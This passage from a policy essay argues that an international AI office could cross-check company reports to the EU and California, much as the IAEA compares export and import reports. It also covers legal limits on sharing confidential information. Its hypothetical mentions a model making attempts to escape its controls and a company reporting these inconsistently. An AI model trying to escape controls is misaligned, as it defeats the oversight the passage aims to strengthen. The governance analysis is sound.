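If regulators did share their reports, the office could compare what a company told two governments, much as the IAEA compares an exporter's report of a shipment with the importer's. Suppose Alder wrote in its EU Model Report that it had seen no attempts by the model to escape its controls, while its confidential summary for California mentioned three. Neither regulator would notice the discrepancy from its own document, but someone who read both would know to ask about it. The explanation might be innocent, for instance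 that the two documents covered different versions of the model.

Current laws make it difficult to share companies' confidential information with an international office. SB 53 lets California pass incident reports to its Legislature, governor and agencies and to the federal government, but it doesn't mention international bodies. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries if they have agreed to protect it. An international office would probably need a separate agreement with the EU and a change to California's law. Companies would also want assurance that a rival's government could not read their security plans, which is a reasonable concern if the office has both American and Chinese staff.

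The IAEA deals with a similar fear by keeping most of what its inspectors learn confidential and publishing its conclusions. An AI office could do the same, as long as its wording made clear what it had been able to check. If it had read only a company's public documents, it could say that they covered what a particular law requires. It would need access to the incident reports and to evidence from outside the company before it could say that it had found no sign of unreported incidents.
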